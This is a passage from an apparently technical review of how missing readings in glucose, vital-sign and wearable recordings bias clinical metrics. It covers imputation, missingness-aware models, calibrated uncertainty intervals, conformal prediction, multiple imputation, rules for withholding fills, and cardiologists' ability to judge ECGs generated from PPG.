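Leaving gaps out gives the right answer only if H is close to V. The midnight losses in the Dutch cohort show how the two can differ even when the cause of the gaps is known. Suppose someone with the cohort's average losses, about 38% between 10 p.m. and 1 a.m. and 10% at other times, is below range 12% of the time in those three hours and 3% of the time otherwise. The true time below range is 4.1%, but the recorded readings give 3.8%, because more readings are missing from the hours when lows are most common.

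Instead of filling the gaps, an analyst can correct this by weighting each reading by one divided by the chance that the sensor kept it. A reading at 11.30 p.m., when 43% of readings were lost, would count as 1.8 readings, and one at noon as 1.1. This restores the 4.1% as long as nights with gaps resemble nights without them. Hospital stays need separate methods because glucose can change considerably between admission and discharge. *Time-In-Range Analyses of Functional Data Subject to Missing* (Yu, Umpierrez and Peng, 2024) presents one for estimating time in range from incomplete inpatient recordings.

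Weighting by the clock doesn't help if glucose control is worse when data go missing. Cichosz, Hartvig and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in Glucose Metrics are Directly Related to Low Coverage*, looked for signs of this in more than 35 million days of data from 97,988 people. Nearly all of them used connected insulin pens, and among those users the median time in range was 42.6% on days with less than 70% of the readings and 57.2% on other days.

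Much of that difference is between people and could be due to age, type of diabetes or income. Comparing days within the same person gives a smaller effect. In the same group, time in range fell by 0.069 percentage points for every percentage point of coverage lost, so a day with half its readings missing would have a time in range about 3.5 percentage points lower than a complete day. The other three data sets showed a similar or somewhat larger effect. The team suggests that people who neglect the sensor on a given day may also neglect their insulin and meals.

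All of these figures come from recorded readings. They show that days with gaps tend to be bad days. It is reasonable to infer that the missing hours were bad too, but the figures don't measure those hours. A partly recorded day may also cover an unrepresentative part of the day, such as the evening alone.

The bias is probably modest for one patient. If 30% of the data are missing and time in range is 15 percentage points lower in the gaps than outside them, leaving the gaps out overstates time in range by 4.5 points. If the difference is five points, the error is 1.5 points. Both errors are smaller than the five-point change that the Dutch team treats as clinically significant. The bias is a greater concern in trials, because one treatment group may lose more data than the other, and a bias of two or three points could then be mistaken for a treatment effect.

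Discarding the whole day increases the error, and Cichosz and colleagues advise against it in their 2026 study. Suppose a patient has 12 complete days with 60% of the time in range, and two days at 45% with half the readings missing. If the missing readings resembled those recorded on the same days, the true figure for all 14 days is 57.9%. Leaving out only the gaps gives 58.8%, while dropping both days, as the semaglutide study's rule would have done, gives 60%.

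### From a filled gap to an insulin dose

*Management insulin dosing for diabetes using a partially observable Markov decision process* (June 2026) comes closest to a treatment decision. The team used 588 recordings of 40 glucose readings each, taken from 38 people around standardised test meals. They hid 5%, 15% or 25% of the readings, at random or in blocks of two to six, and filled the gaps using the mean, linear interpolation or a statistical model. A program then chose no, low, moderate or high insulin.

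The program divides glucose into four bands, with boundaries at 7.8, 11.1 and 14.0 mmol/L (140, 200 and 252 mg/dL). It assumes that a reading may show the wrong band, so it keeps a probability for each one, called its belief b. After insulin level a and a reading in band y, it updates the belief:

b′(s′) ∝ K(y | s′, a) × Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

P is the chance that glucose moves from band s to band s′ at that insulin level, and K is the chance that the sensor then shows band y. The program picks the insulin level with the highest expected total reward.

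A small error in a filled reading can change the program's estimate of the patient's state if it moves the reading into another band. The study starts with probabilities of 20%, 50%, 20% and 10% for the four bands, from lowest to highest. If the patient gets no insulin and the next reading is 11.0 mmol/L, the second band remains the most likely, at 43%. If a fill puts that reading at 11.2, the third band becomes the most likely, at 45%, and the probability of the first drops to zero. A fill of 8.0 would give the same probabilities as 11.0, because both readings are in the second band.

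The statistical model in this comparison is not a trained network like SAITS. It starts from a curve close to the straight line, tries random changes to the missing values, and scores each candidate as

−(1/2σ²) Σ (candidate − starting curve)² + β Σ log(probability of each move between bands) − λ Σ (change in slope)²

The first term favours candidates near the starting curve, the second favours likely moves between glucose bands, and the third favours smooth curves. The model tends to keep high-scoring candidates, and the fill is the average of those it keeps. A fill produced this way will seldom differ much from linear interpolation.

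With 25% of the readings missing in blocks, the mean squared error was 0.0277 for the statistical model and 0.0284 for linear interpolation. Both correspond to a typical error of about 0.17 mmol/L, or 3 mg/dL. The two methods led to insulin choices different from those based on complete data about equally often. Filling gaps with the mean produced much larger errors and changed many more choices.

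This is good evidence against filling glucose gaps with the mean. It shows little about whether a learned imputer would lead to better doses than linear interpolation, because the missing blocks lasted no more than half an hour and interpolation already does well on gaps of that length. The filling was also retrospective, so the test doesn't cover live dosing.

The study also could not detect the most dangerous mistake, a filled value that hides severe hypoglycaemia. The program's lowest band runs from 0 to 7.8 mmol/L, so it treats a hypoglycaemic reading of 3.0 and a normal reading of 6.0 the same, and such a fill would have counted as perfect agreement. The team set the probabilities and rewards by hand, and compared each choice with the program's own choice on complete data, not with the right treatment. They warn against reading the results as dosing advice. The methods section attributes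 the data to real sensors in a Stanford database, but the data statement attributes them to a diabetes simulator, and the paper does not explain the contradiction.

### Models that take the gaps as input

A program that predicts deterioration or recommends treatment doesn't necessarily need a complete recording. The simplest way to handle an incomplete recording is to add a *missingness indicator*, the same mask of ones and zeros that learned imputers receive. Each gap still has to be filled with some number, but the program can learn to ignore that number or to use the gap itself as information.

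GRU-D, the recurrent network that held up well in Turubayev's test with all signals missing, adds the time since the last measurement. For a missing value it uses

x̃ = γ × last reading + (1 − γ) × average

where γ falls from one towards zero as the reading ages, much like the decay factor in BRITS. If the last glucose reading was 110, the average is 150 and γ has fallen to 0.5, the network works with 130. Developers train GRU-D on the outcome they want to predict, such as death in hospital, so the 130 only has to be useful for that prediction. Nobody should put it on a chart as an estimate of the patient's glucose.

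Google's LSM-2 (2025), the best model on the OpenMHC leaderboard, learns directly from incomplete wearable recordings. In training, the software marks the real gaps as missing and scores the model only on measured stretches that it hid, as the masked loss in SAITS does. The real gaps don't have to be filled first, so the model doesn't learn to imitate another method's fills, unlike Giesa's autoencoders, which learned to imitate LOCF. Other software can use the model's internal summary of the day without reconstructing the missing minutes. But like any learned imputer, the model can learn only from recorded values.

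The main objection to all these designs is that a model may learn a hospital's habits instead of its patients' physiology. For example, Kazijevs and Samad observe that doctors tend not to order a test when they expect a normal result. The model then learns that a missing result predicts a good outcome, but this depends on the doctors' judgement and will stop being true if the hospital starts testing everyone each morning.

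Wearables have the same problem. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients on a ward are deteriorating, and that the sensor drops out in 30% of them and in 10% of the others. Of the 120 patients with gaps, 30, or 25%, are deteriorating. On a second ward, the same share of patients are deteriorating, but poor wireless coverage causes dropouts in 30% of patients regardless of their condition, so only 10% of those with gaps are deteriorating. A model trained on the first ward would still assign a 25% risk to patients with gaps, and nurses would be called to many who had only walked out of wireless range.

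The information is still worth keeping, since lost fetal signals were associated with asphyxia even after adjustment. But it makes sense to record why each gap occurred and to test the model on a ward with different equipment before trusting it there.

### How much error a decision can tolerate

Reconstruction error is a poor guide to whether a decision will be right. CAIR and linear interpolation had almost the same RMSE on arterial pressure but recovered very different amounts of time outside the normal band. In Giesa's study, fills with clearly different errors led to similar predictions of death, and in van Rossum's, such fills seldom changed early warning points.

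The distance between the patient's result and the limit is more informative. In the Dutch cohort, losing 30% of two weeks' readings changed time below range by no more than one percentage point in 95% of recordings. If other patients' gaps are similar, a result of 1% will probably stay within the limit however the gaps are handled, provided the method is sensible, but a result of 3.5% could cross it.

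For short gaps a clinician doesn't even need that assumption. Time below range is highest if every missing reading was low, which gives (1 − f)V + f. This stays under 4% as long as

f < (0.04 − V) / (1 − V)

A patient with 2% of recorded readings below range can lose up to 2% of the data, or almost seven hours in two weeks, and still be certain to meet the target, whatever the missing readings would have been. The patient in the first example, with 3.74% of recorded readings below range, can lose only 54 minutes, less than half the length of the gap.

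## Uncertainty estimates for filled values

A fill of 115 mg/dL looks the same on a chart whether the method could be off by 5 mg/dL or by 50. An uncertainty interval shows how large the error is likely to be. If software reports 95% intervals, such as 98 to 132 mg/dL for this fill, then 95% of those intervals should contain the true value. Nobody can check this for a single real gap, but a masking test can check it over many artificial ones. *Coverage* is the share of hidden true values that fall inside their intervals. If 95% intervals cover only 80% of the hidden values, they are too narrow, and anyone who relies on them will be too confident.

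A useful interval has the right coverage and is narrow enough to inform a decision. An interval from 40 to 400 mg/dL would contain nearly every glucose value, but it would be too wide to inform one.

A method is *calibrated* if its coverage is right at every level, not only at 95%. Hossain and Milani (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measure this with the expected calibration error, the average distance between the stated level q and the coverage Cov(q):

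ECE = (1/|Q|) Σ |Cov(q) − q|

Here Q is the set of levels tested. If a method's 50%, 80% and 90% intervals cover 40%, 65% and 80% of the true values, its error is (10 + 15 + 10)/3, or about 12 percentage points.

### A band for the straight line

Linear interpolation normally gives no uncertainty interval, but a simple model of the signal provides one. Suppose glucose follows a *random walk*, in which each five-minute change averages zero, has standard deviation σ and is independent of earlier changes. The last reading before the gap, x_a, is at step 0 and the first reading after it, x_b, is at step T, where each step is five minutes.

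At step s, x_a is an estimate of the missing value with variance σ²s, because s random changes have accumulated since that reading. Working backwards, x_b is an estimate with variance σ²(T − s). The best combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, which gives

x_a(T − s)/T + x_b s/T

This is the straight line. The inverse variances add up, so the variance around the line is

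σ²s(T − s)/T

If the changes are normally distributed, so is the missing value. *Diffusion Transformers for Imputation* (2025) uses the same property for Gaussian processes in general.

The band has zero width at both ends of the gap and is widest in the middle. A 60-minute gap has 12 five-minute steps. If the typical change per step is 5 mg/dL, the variance at the midpoint is 25 × 6 × 6/12 = 75. The standard deviation is then 8.7, so the 95% band is about ±17 mg/dL. For the lunchtime gap, with readings of 110 at noon and 120 at 1 p.m., the estimate at 12.30 becomes 115 ± 17 mg/dL.

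If a meal had raised the true value to 180, the band would still miss it by 48 mg/dL. A peak that high is more than seven standard deviations from the line, which makes it practically impossible under the random walk model. That model assumes the changes between readings are independent, but glucose rises for many readings in a row after a meal, so the band is too narrow.

Measured errors show the same weakness. Under the random-walk model, the average variance around the line is σ²(n + 2)/6 for a gap of n missing readings. The typical error should grow by a factor of √(14/5), or 1.7, between a gap of three readings (15 minutes) and one of twelve (an hour). In the glucose test by Huang and colleagues, interpolation's RMSE grew by a factor of 2.8. A random-walk band fitted to the 15-minute gaps would predict an RMSE of 5.4 mg/dL for hour-long gaps, but the measured RMSE was 9.1 mg/dL. If the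 errors were normally distributed, the band's 95% intervals would cover only about 75% of the true values in those gaps. Measuring the errors separately for each gap length is safer than extrapolating with the formula.

A clinician may care less about the value at 12.30 than about whether glucose dropped below 70 at any moment in the gap. The random walk gives an answer to that too. For a limit L below both end readings, the probability that the path crossed it is

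exp[−2(x_a − L)(x_b − L) / (σ²T)]

Suppose glucose reads 90 before a one-hour gap and 85 after it, with σ still at 5. The probability that glucose fell below 70 at some point during the gap is exp(−2 × 20 × 15/300), or about 14%, although the probability that it was below 70 at the midpoint is only 2%. The interpolated line never goes below 85. The 14% depends on the random-walk assumption as much as the band does, but reporting it is less misleading than reporting the line alone.

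A more cautious band requires only an assumed limit on how fast the value can change. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Continuous-Time Trajectories under Random Sampling* (2026) uses such a limit to extend intervals from sampled times to the times between them. If glucose could never change by more than 3 mg/dL per minute, its value at 12.30 would have to lie between 30 and 200 mg/dL. That range includes the peak of 180 but also severe hypoglycaemia, so it is too wide to guide treatment.

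### How learned models produce an interval

Values filled by a learned model have two kinds of uncertainty. In the oxygen example, the level falls to 85% in 5% of gaps between two readings of 96%, and more training data would not show which gaps those are. This is *aleatory* uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from the model's own limits, such as too few training recordings, and more data can reduce it.

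An *ensemble* is several copies of a model, trained from different random starting points or on different samples of the data. The spread of the values they fill in is the uncertainty estimate. Hossain and Milani found that calibration improved little beyond five runs. Monte Carlo dropout, a variant that takes less computation, trains one network and runs it repeatedly with randomly chosen parts switched off.

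Both approaches can overlook aleatory uncertainty. With enough data, five networks trained on squared error would all fill the oxygen gap with about 95.45%, even though the true standard deviation is 2.4 percentage points. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that a filled value is right.

GP-VAE and CSDI can represent this uncertainty with a 90% interval that runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of their draws. However, *GAUDI* (2026) reports that in tests on air-quality data, CSDI's 90% intervals covered only 63% of the true values, and those of the paper's new diffusion model covered 53%. Both figures come from 20 draws per gap, which is too few. If the team used ordinary percentiles, 20 draws from a perfect model would cover about 81%, so the small sample explains less than half of the shortfall. In Hossain and Milani's tests, a diffusion model needed 50 to 70 draws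 for its best calibration.

A model can also learn to output the percentiles directly. For the 95th percentile, developers train it with a loss equal to 0.95 times the error in mg/dL when the true value is above the output, and 0.05 times the error when it is below. The average loss is lowest when 5% of the true values lie above the output. Le Naour and colleagues used this type of loss to score nine percentiles per fill on eleven non-medical data sets. TabPFN-TS had the lowest loss, at 0.241, compared with 0.453 for CSDI and 0.476 for a version of SAITS trained separately for each percentile.

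They suggest that the foundation models are also better calibrated, but this score can't establish that, because it rewards accurate fills as well as correct intervals. The same goes for the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which Bishop and colleagues define as

CRPS(F, x) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ x})² dz

where F(z) is the predicted probability that the value is at most z, and x is the true value. In the air-quality tests, CSDI had the best score of this kind (0.198, against 0.247 for GAUDI) with the 90% intervals that covered 63%. A developer who reports only such a score hasn't shown that the intervals work.

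### Setting the width from past errors

*Conformal prediction* sets the width of an interval from errors on known values, so it works with any filling method, including linear interpolation. In its simplest form it has four steps:

1. Hide one gap in each of n recordings that played no part in training.
2. Fill the gaps and note the absolute error at the midpoint of each.
3. Sort the errors. For a 90% interval, find the error ranked 0.9(n + 1), rounded up.
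4. Add and subtract that error from each new fill.

With 99 calibration gaps, the software uses the 90th smallest error as the margin on each side of a filled value. If that error is 23 mg/dL, a new filled value of 115 mg/dL gets an interval of 92 to 138 mg/dL.

If the new gap is like the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds even if the errors aren't normally distributed or the model is poor, though a poor model produces wide intervals. The gaps must be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. A new sensor, a sicker group of patients or a different cause of gaps can break this assumption.

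*SPLICE* (2026), which fills gaps in electricity-demand records, notes that seasonal drift and growth routinely violate exchangeability. To keep coverage correct over the long run, it widens its intervals after a true value falls outside them and narrows them after one falls inside. This adaptive method requires the true values, which usually never become available for a real gap on a hospital ward. The software could therefore adapt only to gaps it created itself by hiding recorded values.

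An interval with the right coverage at the midpoint can have too little coverage for the gap as a whole. If twelve readings each had a 90% interval and their errors were independent, all twelve would lie inside their intervals only 28% of the time. Errors at neighbouring readings are correlated, so the real figure would be higher, but still below 90%. Using the largest error in each calibration gap instead of the midpoint error gives a band for the whole curve. *CoCAI* (2025) produces such a band more efficiently for CSDI. It notes that the range of CSDI's draws has no coverage guarantee in general, and adds a conformal adjustment at each time step so that the whole curve lies inside the band with the stated probability.

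Related methods predict an outcome, such as death, from records with missing inputs. *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* (2025) proves that these predictions keep their intended coverage on average, whatever the filling method and whatever the reason values are missing. It also proves that coverage differs between patterns of missing data, so patients whose blood pressure is missing could get less reliable predictions than average.

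Calibrating each pattern of missing values separately would solve this if there were enough examples of each, but ten signals have 1,023 patterns in which at least one signal is present. *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports that too few calibration samples can make the intervals for some patterns infinitely wide, and that randomly drawn fills work better than fixed ones for this kind of calibration. *Beyond Imputation* (2026) still has only an approximate guarantee for all patterns at once. Taking missingness into account may have a modest practical effect. In *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026), it changed the prediction for about 1% of test patients on average in one multi-hospital intensive care data set.

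### Calibration on health data

Few studies of health data have checked the coverage of intervals for filled values, and their results vary widely. In brain-imaging data, *HIMCE* (2026) raised the coverage of nominal 90% intervals from 55% with an earlier method to 76%. MICE, the established regression method, reached 93%. MICE was also the best calibrated method overall in Hossain and Milani's study of five ordinary data tables, one about cancer, although other methods were more accurate. SoftImpute was accurate on most tables, but its intervals were very unreliable. Calibration generally worsened from MCAR to MAR and again to MNAR.

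Researchers working on vital signs have mostly tested whether fills with larger stated uncertainty also have larger errors. In *Impute With Confidence*, Weatherhead and Goldenberg (2025) ran SAITS and a plain transformer on hourly vital signs from three intensive care datasets, 16 times each with dropout active. Errors were generally larger where the 16 fills were more spread out. The spread is therefore useful for ranking fills by likely error, but the study doesn't report coverage, which is how often the true value falls within a stated interval. It therefore doesn't show how many mmHg to allow on either side of a filled blood pressure.

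*Integrative Analysis and Imputation of Multiple Data Streams via Deep Gaussian Processes* (Septiandri, Ming and colleagues, 2025) filled gaps in hourly blood results from 14 paediatric intensive care admissions. The model's uncertainty about lactate, a sign of poor oxygen supply, was smaller when carbon dioxide and salt levels were available than when all three were missing. Uncertainty should shrink when more data are available, but this paper also reports no coverage figure.

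*Non-invasive Blood Glucose Estimation from Wearable Physiological Signals* (2026) reports interval coverage for a related task, estimating glucose from a wearable's optical pulse signal. Its calibrated 95% intervals covered 94.4% of the reference values on average. This result applies to times when the device was recording; the study used linear interpolation to fill gaps caused by bathing or recharging.

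None of these studies reports interval coverage for filled values by both gap length and patient state. *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* (2026) comes closer, but for forecasts, checking 80% intervals for 14 variables at 1, 6, 24 and 72 hours ahead, before and after recalibration. A study of filled gaps could do the same at 5, 15, 30 and 60 minutes, and separately for stable periods, meals and lows, the states in which Dolatpour Fathkouhi and colleagues compared errors.

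### Why 95% coverage can miss most events

Separate figures matter because an average can hide a nearly complete failure. Suppose a patient is stable 95% of the time, and that a method's 95% intervals cover 99% of the values in stable periods but only 20% in transients. For 10,000 hidden readings:

| State | Readings | Inside the interval | Outside | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 9,500 | 9,405 | 95 | 99% |
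| Transient | 500 | 100 | 400 | 20% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,505 | 495 | 95% |

Overall coverage is almost exactly right, but four out of five true values that fall outside their intervals occur during transients. This is consistent with a conformal guarantee, which applies only to average coverage.

In the oxygen example, an interval containing only the value 96% has exactly 95% coverage but excludes every fall. Widening it to 85–96% raises coverage to 100%, but a nurse would see the same wide range after every gap. When the plausible values form two separate groups, the probability of a fall is more informative than any interval.

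Developers can improve coverage during transients by calibrating separately for different kinds of gap, but only for kinds the software can recognise from the recording, such as long gaps or gaps soon after a logged meal.

Intervals calibrated on deliberately hidden values can cover too few real gaps if the sensor fails more often when readings are abnormal, and the calibration cannot detect this. In the earlier example, the oximeter dropped out five times as often during falls in saturation, so 50 of the 240 real gaps occurred during one. An interval containing only a saturation of 96% would cover 95% of the visible stretches but only 190 of the 240 gaps, or 79%. If the probe is slightly more likely to fail during a fall, more than 5% of gaps will occur during falls, so a true 95% interval has to include a saturation of 85%.

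The choice of which gaps to hide matters even without such a mechanism. In the glucose tests by Huang's team, interpolation's errors on scattered hidden readings would give a 95% band of about ±6 mg/dL. When the team hid stretches of high and low glucose, interpolation's typical error was about five times that margin.

The available inputs can also differ between gaps. *Evaluating Deep Multivariate Imputation Models on Wearable Device Data* followed one person with epilepsy who wore a smartwatch. During heart-rate gaps of typical length, an average of 3.8 of the other eight signals kept recording. In the longest quarter of gaps, which accounted for 79% of the missing heart-rate minutes, the average was only 2.1. If developers calibrate an interval while all the other signals are present, it will probably be too narrow when most of them are missing.

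### Multiple imputation: several fills instead of one

Even a well-calibrated interval is useless if the data export contains only the filled value, because later software will treat that value as a measurement.

*Multiple imputation* avoids this by producing m complete versions of the data, each with different random draws in the gaps. An analyst runs the same analysis on every version and combines the results with rules that Donald Rubin developed. If Q_j is the estimate from version j and U_j is its variance, the combined estimate is the average Q̄, and its variance is

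V = Ū + (1 + 1/m)B, with B = Σ (Q_j − Q̄)² / (m − 1)

Ū, the average of the U_j, is the uncertainty that would remain if nothing were missing. B measures how much the answer changes from one set of fills to another. The extra B/m term accounts for the limited number of filled versions.

Suppose a trial compares time in range between two treatments, and five filled versions of the data give differences of 2, 5, 3, 6 and 4 percentage points, each with a standard error of 1.8. The combined estimate is their mean, 4 points. The average within-version variance, Ū, is 3.24, and the variance between the five estimates, B, is 2.5. The total variance is 3.24 + 1.2 × 2.5 = 6.24, so the standard error is 2.5. An analyst who used only the last version would report a difference of 4 ± 3.5 points, and one treatment would appear better. The combined result is about 4 ± 4.9 points, which is compatible with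 no difference.

The versions have to contain random draws, not best guesses. In one simulation, Grzesiak and colleagues got a slope of 1.5 instead of 1 when they filled gaps with the predicted mean, but 1.03 when they discarded the incomplete pairs. Running linear interpolation five times doesn't help, because it gives the same line each time and makes B zero. An analyst could add random paths from the random-walk model to the line, though those paths would again not account for meals.

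*Predictive Uncertainty in Short-Term PV Forecasting under Missing Data* (2026) tested how missing data affects uncertainty in solar power forecasts. Multiple imputation corrected overconfident intervals while barely changing the forecasts' accuracy. Most of the additional uncertainty came from gaps in the data used to make a forecast rather than in the training data. A hospital might see something similar if it trained an alarm model on good recordings and then ran it on a patient whose sensor kept slipping.

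Multiple imputation does not solve the MNAR problem. If every draw comes from a model trained on too few falls, the versions will be similar because they share the same bias, and B will be too small.

### A rule for refusing to fill

Some gaps are too uncertain to fill, and software needs a rule for recognising them. *SafeImpute* (He, Ai and colleagues, 2026) presents one for HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the past few months. The model fills in a missing result and gives it a risk score. The score is high if the filled value changes when the software leaves out some of the related visits, or if there are few related visits.

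The team then compares the score with fills whose true values are known. For n calibration fills, the new fill gets the value

p = (1 + number of unacceptable calibration fills with a lower risk score) / (n + 1)

A small p means that few bad fills have looked this safe. The software sorts the m candidate fills by p, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p is at most kα/m, and releases those k. If the calibration and new fills are exchangeable, on average no more than a share α of the released fills should be unacceptable. These are the results, with the error limit in percentage points of HbA1c:

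| Data set | Error limit | α | Unacceptable, all fills | Released | Unacceptable, released fills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic | 0.6 | 15% | 38% | 11% | 0% |
| MIMIC-III | 1.0 | 35% | 43% | 9% | 37% |
| MIMIC-IV | 1.0 | 35% | 45% | 18% | 34% |

The fourth column is calculated from the published rates. The rule withheld at least 82% of the fills in each data set. In the two larger collections, about a third of the fills it released were wrong by at least one percentage point, which is not good enough for treatment. The perfect result from the Mayo Clinic is weak evidence, because the percentages correspond to only six released fills out of 53. Even if the true error rate were 39%, all six would be acceptable about one time in 20. The evaluation also hid results from tests that doctors had ordered, and patients whose doctors ordered no test may differ from those who were tested.

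In the study by Weatherhead and Goldenberg, leaving the least certain values missing sometimes improved predictions of death. Filling the 60% of missing values with the most certain estimates worked best in one experiment, while 20% worked best in another, and many experiments showed no clear optimum. A hospital would therefore have to choose the cut-off using its own data.

A simpler rule is based on gap length. *GlucoFM* (2026), a foundation model for glucose data, splits a recording at any gap longer than an hour and leaves shorter gaps marked as missing. Huang's team also considers about an hour the limit for clinical use, because the readings on either side of a longer gap don't contain the information needed to restore a peak.

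One fixed limit on gap length doesn't suit every patient, because the width of the random-walk band depends on σ, the typical change between readings. If a clinic accepts an uncertainty of ±w at the midpoint, the longest gap it can fill is T = (2w/(1.96σ))² steps. With w at 15 mg/dL and five-minute steps, the limit is 47 minutes when σ is 5 mg/dL and 12 minutes when σ is 10 mg/dL, as it might be after a meal. Real errors grow faster with gap length than the formula predicts, so a clinic should check these limits by hiding known readings from its own patients and comparing them with the filled values.

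A usable report on a fill therefore needs the interval, the length of the gap, the inputs and the outcome of the refusal rule. For two glucose gaps, with a limit of ±15 mg/dL, it might look like this:

| | Overnight gap | Lunchtime gap |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 20 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Inputs | Readings on both sides; no meal logged | Readings on both sides; lunch logged at 12.05 |
| Typical five-minute change | 3 mg/dL | 5 mg/dL |
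| 95% interval at the midpoint | ±6 mg/dL | ±17 mg/dL, not valid after a meal |
| Result | Filled and marked as an estimate | Left blank |

The uncertainty band for the lunchtime gap is too wide to allow filling. Even if the band were narrower, the logged meal would be reason enough to leave the gap unfilled, because the random-walk model doesn't apply to a gap that includes a meal. The rule should also prohibit filling when the gap is longer than any in the calibration test, when a required companion signal is missing, or when the patient's condition may have caused the dropout.

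Refusing to fill some gaps can skew summaries. The gaps that pass the rule are mostly short and fall in stable periods, so filling them adds stable readings while unstable periods stay blank. If software then calculates time below range from all measured and filled values, the result may be too low. Alongside the percentage, the software should report how much of the period it left blank.

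## Studies of clinicians: spotting and overseeing reconstructed signals

A refusal rule still lets some bad fills through. The usual safeguard is for a clinician to check the chart before acting on it, which helps only if the clinician can recognise a wrong fill by eye or find out in some other way what happened during the gap. The most relevant reader study tested cardiologists on whole ECGs generated from the optical pulse signal, which is a harder reconstruction than filling a gap.

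### Five cardiologists and a generated ECG

In *PPGFlowECG*, Fang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained a generative model on about ten million pairs of ten-second PPG and ECG recordings from emergency patients. The trained model receives only the PPG and produces an ECG for the same ten seconds.

Bao and colleagues treat generating an ECG from PPG as a different task from repairing a damaged recording, because the ECG may contain details that nobody can infer from the PPG. PPG shows when each pulse of blood reaches the skin. ECG shows how the electrical signal spread through the heart, which can differ between two patients with the same pulse. A model that fills a two-second gap in an ECG can use the patient's beats on either side, whereas PPGFlowECG never receives a measured ECG beat. But the PPG sensor kept recording, so PPGFlowECG has evidence of when each beat occurred.

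In the first task, five cardiologists (one junior, three mid-level and one senior) each looked at 50 real and 50 generated ECGs in random order and judged which were real. Most scored close to 50%, as expected from guessing. One scored 65%, which a guesser would reach only about one time in 500, so that reader could probably detect some difference. With only 100 traces per reader, the test cannot rule out a slight ability in the others. Even a cardiologist who is right 65% of the time after being told that half the traces are fake would be a weak safeguard on a ward where nobody has given that warning.

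The second task was diagnostic. The same cardiologists looked for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm, in 100 segments, half of which contained it. They did so with PPG alone, with PPG and a generated ECG, and with PPG and the real ECG. These are the averages, with the standard deviation across the five readers in brackets:

| Signals shown | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
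|---|---|---|---|
| PPG alone | 0.81 (0.13) | 0.68 (0.15) | 0.85 (0.07) |
| PPG and generated ECG | 0.87 (0.09) | 0.92 (0.04) | 0.88 (0.11) |
| PPG and real ECG | 0.89 (0.07) | 0.88 (0.09) | 0.93 (0.05) |

Sensitivity is the share of fibrillation segments that the cardiologists identified, and specificity is the share of other segments that they correctly identified as free of it. The rise in sensitivity from 0.68 to 0.92 is the most convincing result in the table. Accuracy is harder to interpret because it excludes segments that the cardiologists chose to skip. If they had judged equal numbers of both kinds, accuracy would be the midpoint of sensitivity and specificity, or 0.77 for PPG alone. The reported 0.81 suggests that they skipped more of the segments with fibrillation. The midpoints for the other two rows are almost equal, at 0.90 and 0.91.

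At these rates, if 50 of 1,000 people screened have atrial fibrillation, cardiologists would find 34 of them from PPG alone, with about 143 false alarms. They would find 46 from the generated ECG, with 114 false alarms, and 44 from the real ECG, with about 67 false alarms. The generated trace looks useful for a screening programme that follows every positive result with a real ECG, but it would be much riskier as the basis for starting a blood thinner.

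### Where the improvement can come from

The generated ECG can't contain evidence that the PPG lacked. Lomoio, Veltri and Guzzi (2026) state in *BiMa-ECGSR* that a reconstruction is a function of the measured signals (plus random noise, if the model is generative), so it can't add diagnostic information. The cardiologists probably did better because the model presented an irregular pulse as an ECG, which they had years of practice reading. That is a real benefit, but displaying the probability of fibrillation as text, calculated from the same PPG, might have helped as much without showing anyone an ECG that no electrode recorded. The reader study did not include that comparison.

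Atrial fibrillation is also a favourable case, because it makes the pulse irregular as well as the ECG. Fang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise six groups of heart and vessel disease from generated ECGs. Its AUROC was 0.71 for atrial fibrillation and flutter, but 0.62 for conduction block and 0.60 for heart failure (0.5 is chance). The disease labels came from the diagnosis codes of the hospital visit, so the AUROC would not have been close to 1 even with real ECGs. The ECGs in the realism test came from patients with the same six groups of disease, so the cardiologists found generated traces hard to distinguish from real ones even for conditions in which the generated signal carried little diagnostic information.

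Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PPG2ECG*, later measured how closely such traces follow the patient's own ECG by running PPGFlowECG and three other generators on recordings from the same emergency department. The average correlation between PPGFlowECG's output and the real trace was 0.005, practically zero. Their own model, which adds a simplified simulation of the heartbeat to the training, reached 0.19. Small timing errors partly explain these low correlations, because an ECG beat is so narrow that a shift of a twentieth of a second can ruin the match. PPGFlowECG may also have been at a disadvantage in the re-run, since its MAE was 0.87, compared with 0.73 in the original paper.

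These scores have little to do with how a signal looks, as the RMSE shows. Wang's team rescaled every ten-second window to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so a flat line at zero would have an RMSE of 1.00. Their model scored 1.07, slightly worse than the flat line. A perfectly realistic ECG unrelated to the patient's would score about √2, or 1.41, for the same reason that a random draw doubled the squared error in the oxygen example. Two older generators in Fang's comparison scored 1.40 and 1.41.

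Doctors also measure intervals on an ECG. The PR interval, from the start of the atria's activation to the start of the ventricles', normally lasts 120 to 200 milliseconds. The QRS complex, the spike produced by the ventricles, normally lasts less than 120. These are the average errors in milliseconds:

| Interval | PPGFlowECG | CardioGAN (2021) | PPG2ECG |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR | 68.9 | 65.2 | 59.9 |
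| QRS | 48.1 | 43.0 | 38.6 |
| QT | 32.5 | 56.3 | 29.3 |

An error of 39 milliseconds can make a normal QRS of 90 milliseconds look like a conduction block at 129, or make a real block look normal. Most of the cardiologists could not tell PPGFlowECG's traces from real ones, but it was less accurate on the first two intervals than a GAN from 2021. Wang and colleagues describe their disease-detection results as a test of usefulness, not as evidence for diagnosis by the model alone.

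Example traces in a paper can be misleading too. The three Wang's team chose to show have correlations of 0.84, 0.90 and 0.93 with the real ECG, but the average correlation was 0.19. Lomoio's team used a fixed rule to pick one set of examples from near the top of the ranking and one from near the bottom. The reconstructions in the lower set missed features in individual leads.

Some published correlations are far higher. In *BeatFlow-ECG*, Kamel, Selim and colleagues (2026) generated ECGs from wrist PPG and motion sensors and report correlations of 0.98 with the real trace. They always tested the model on a person whose data were not used to train it. One of the two data sets covers 15 people during daily activities, and the subjects were mostly healthy. A model that has learned the shape of a normal heartbeat can do very well on such people. ECGs are recorded to find abnormal beats, and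 the result doesn't show whether the model would reproduce one.
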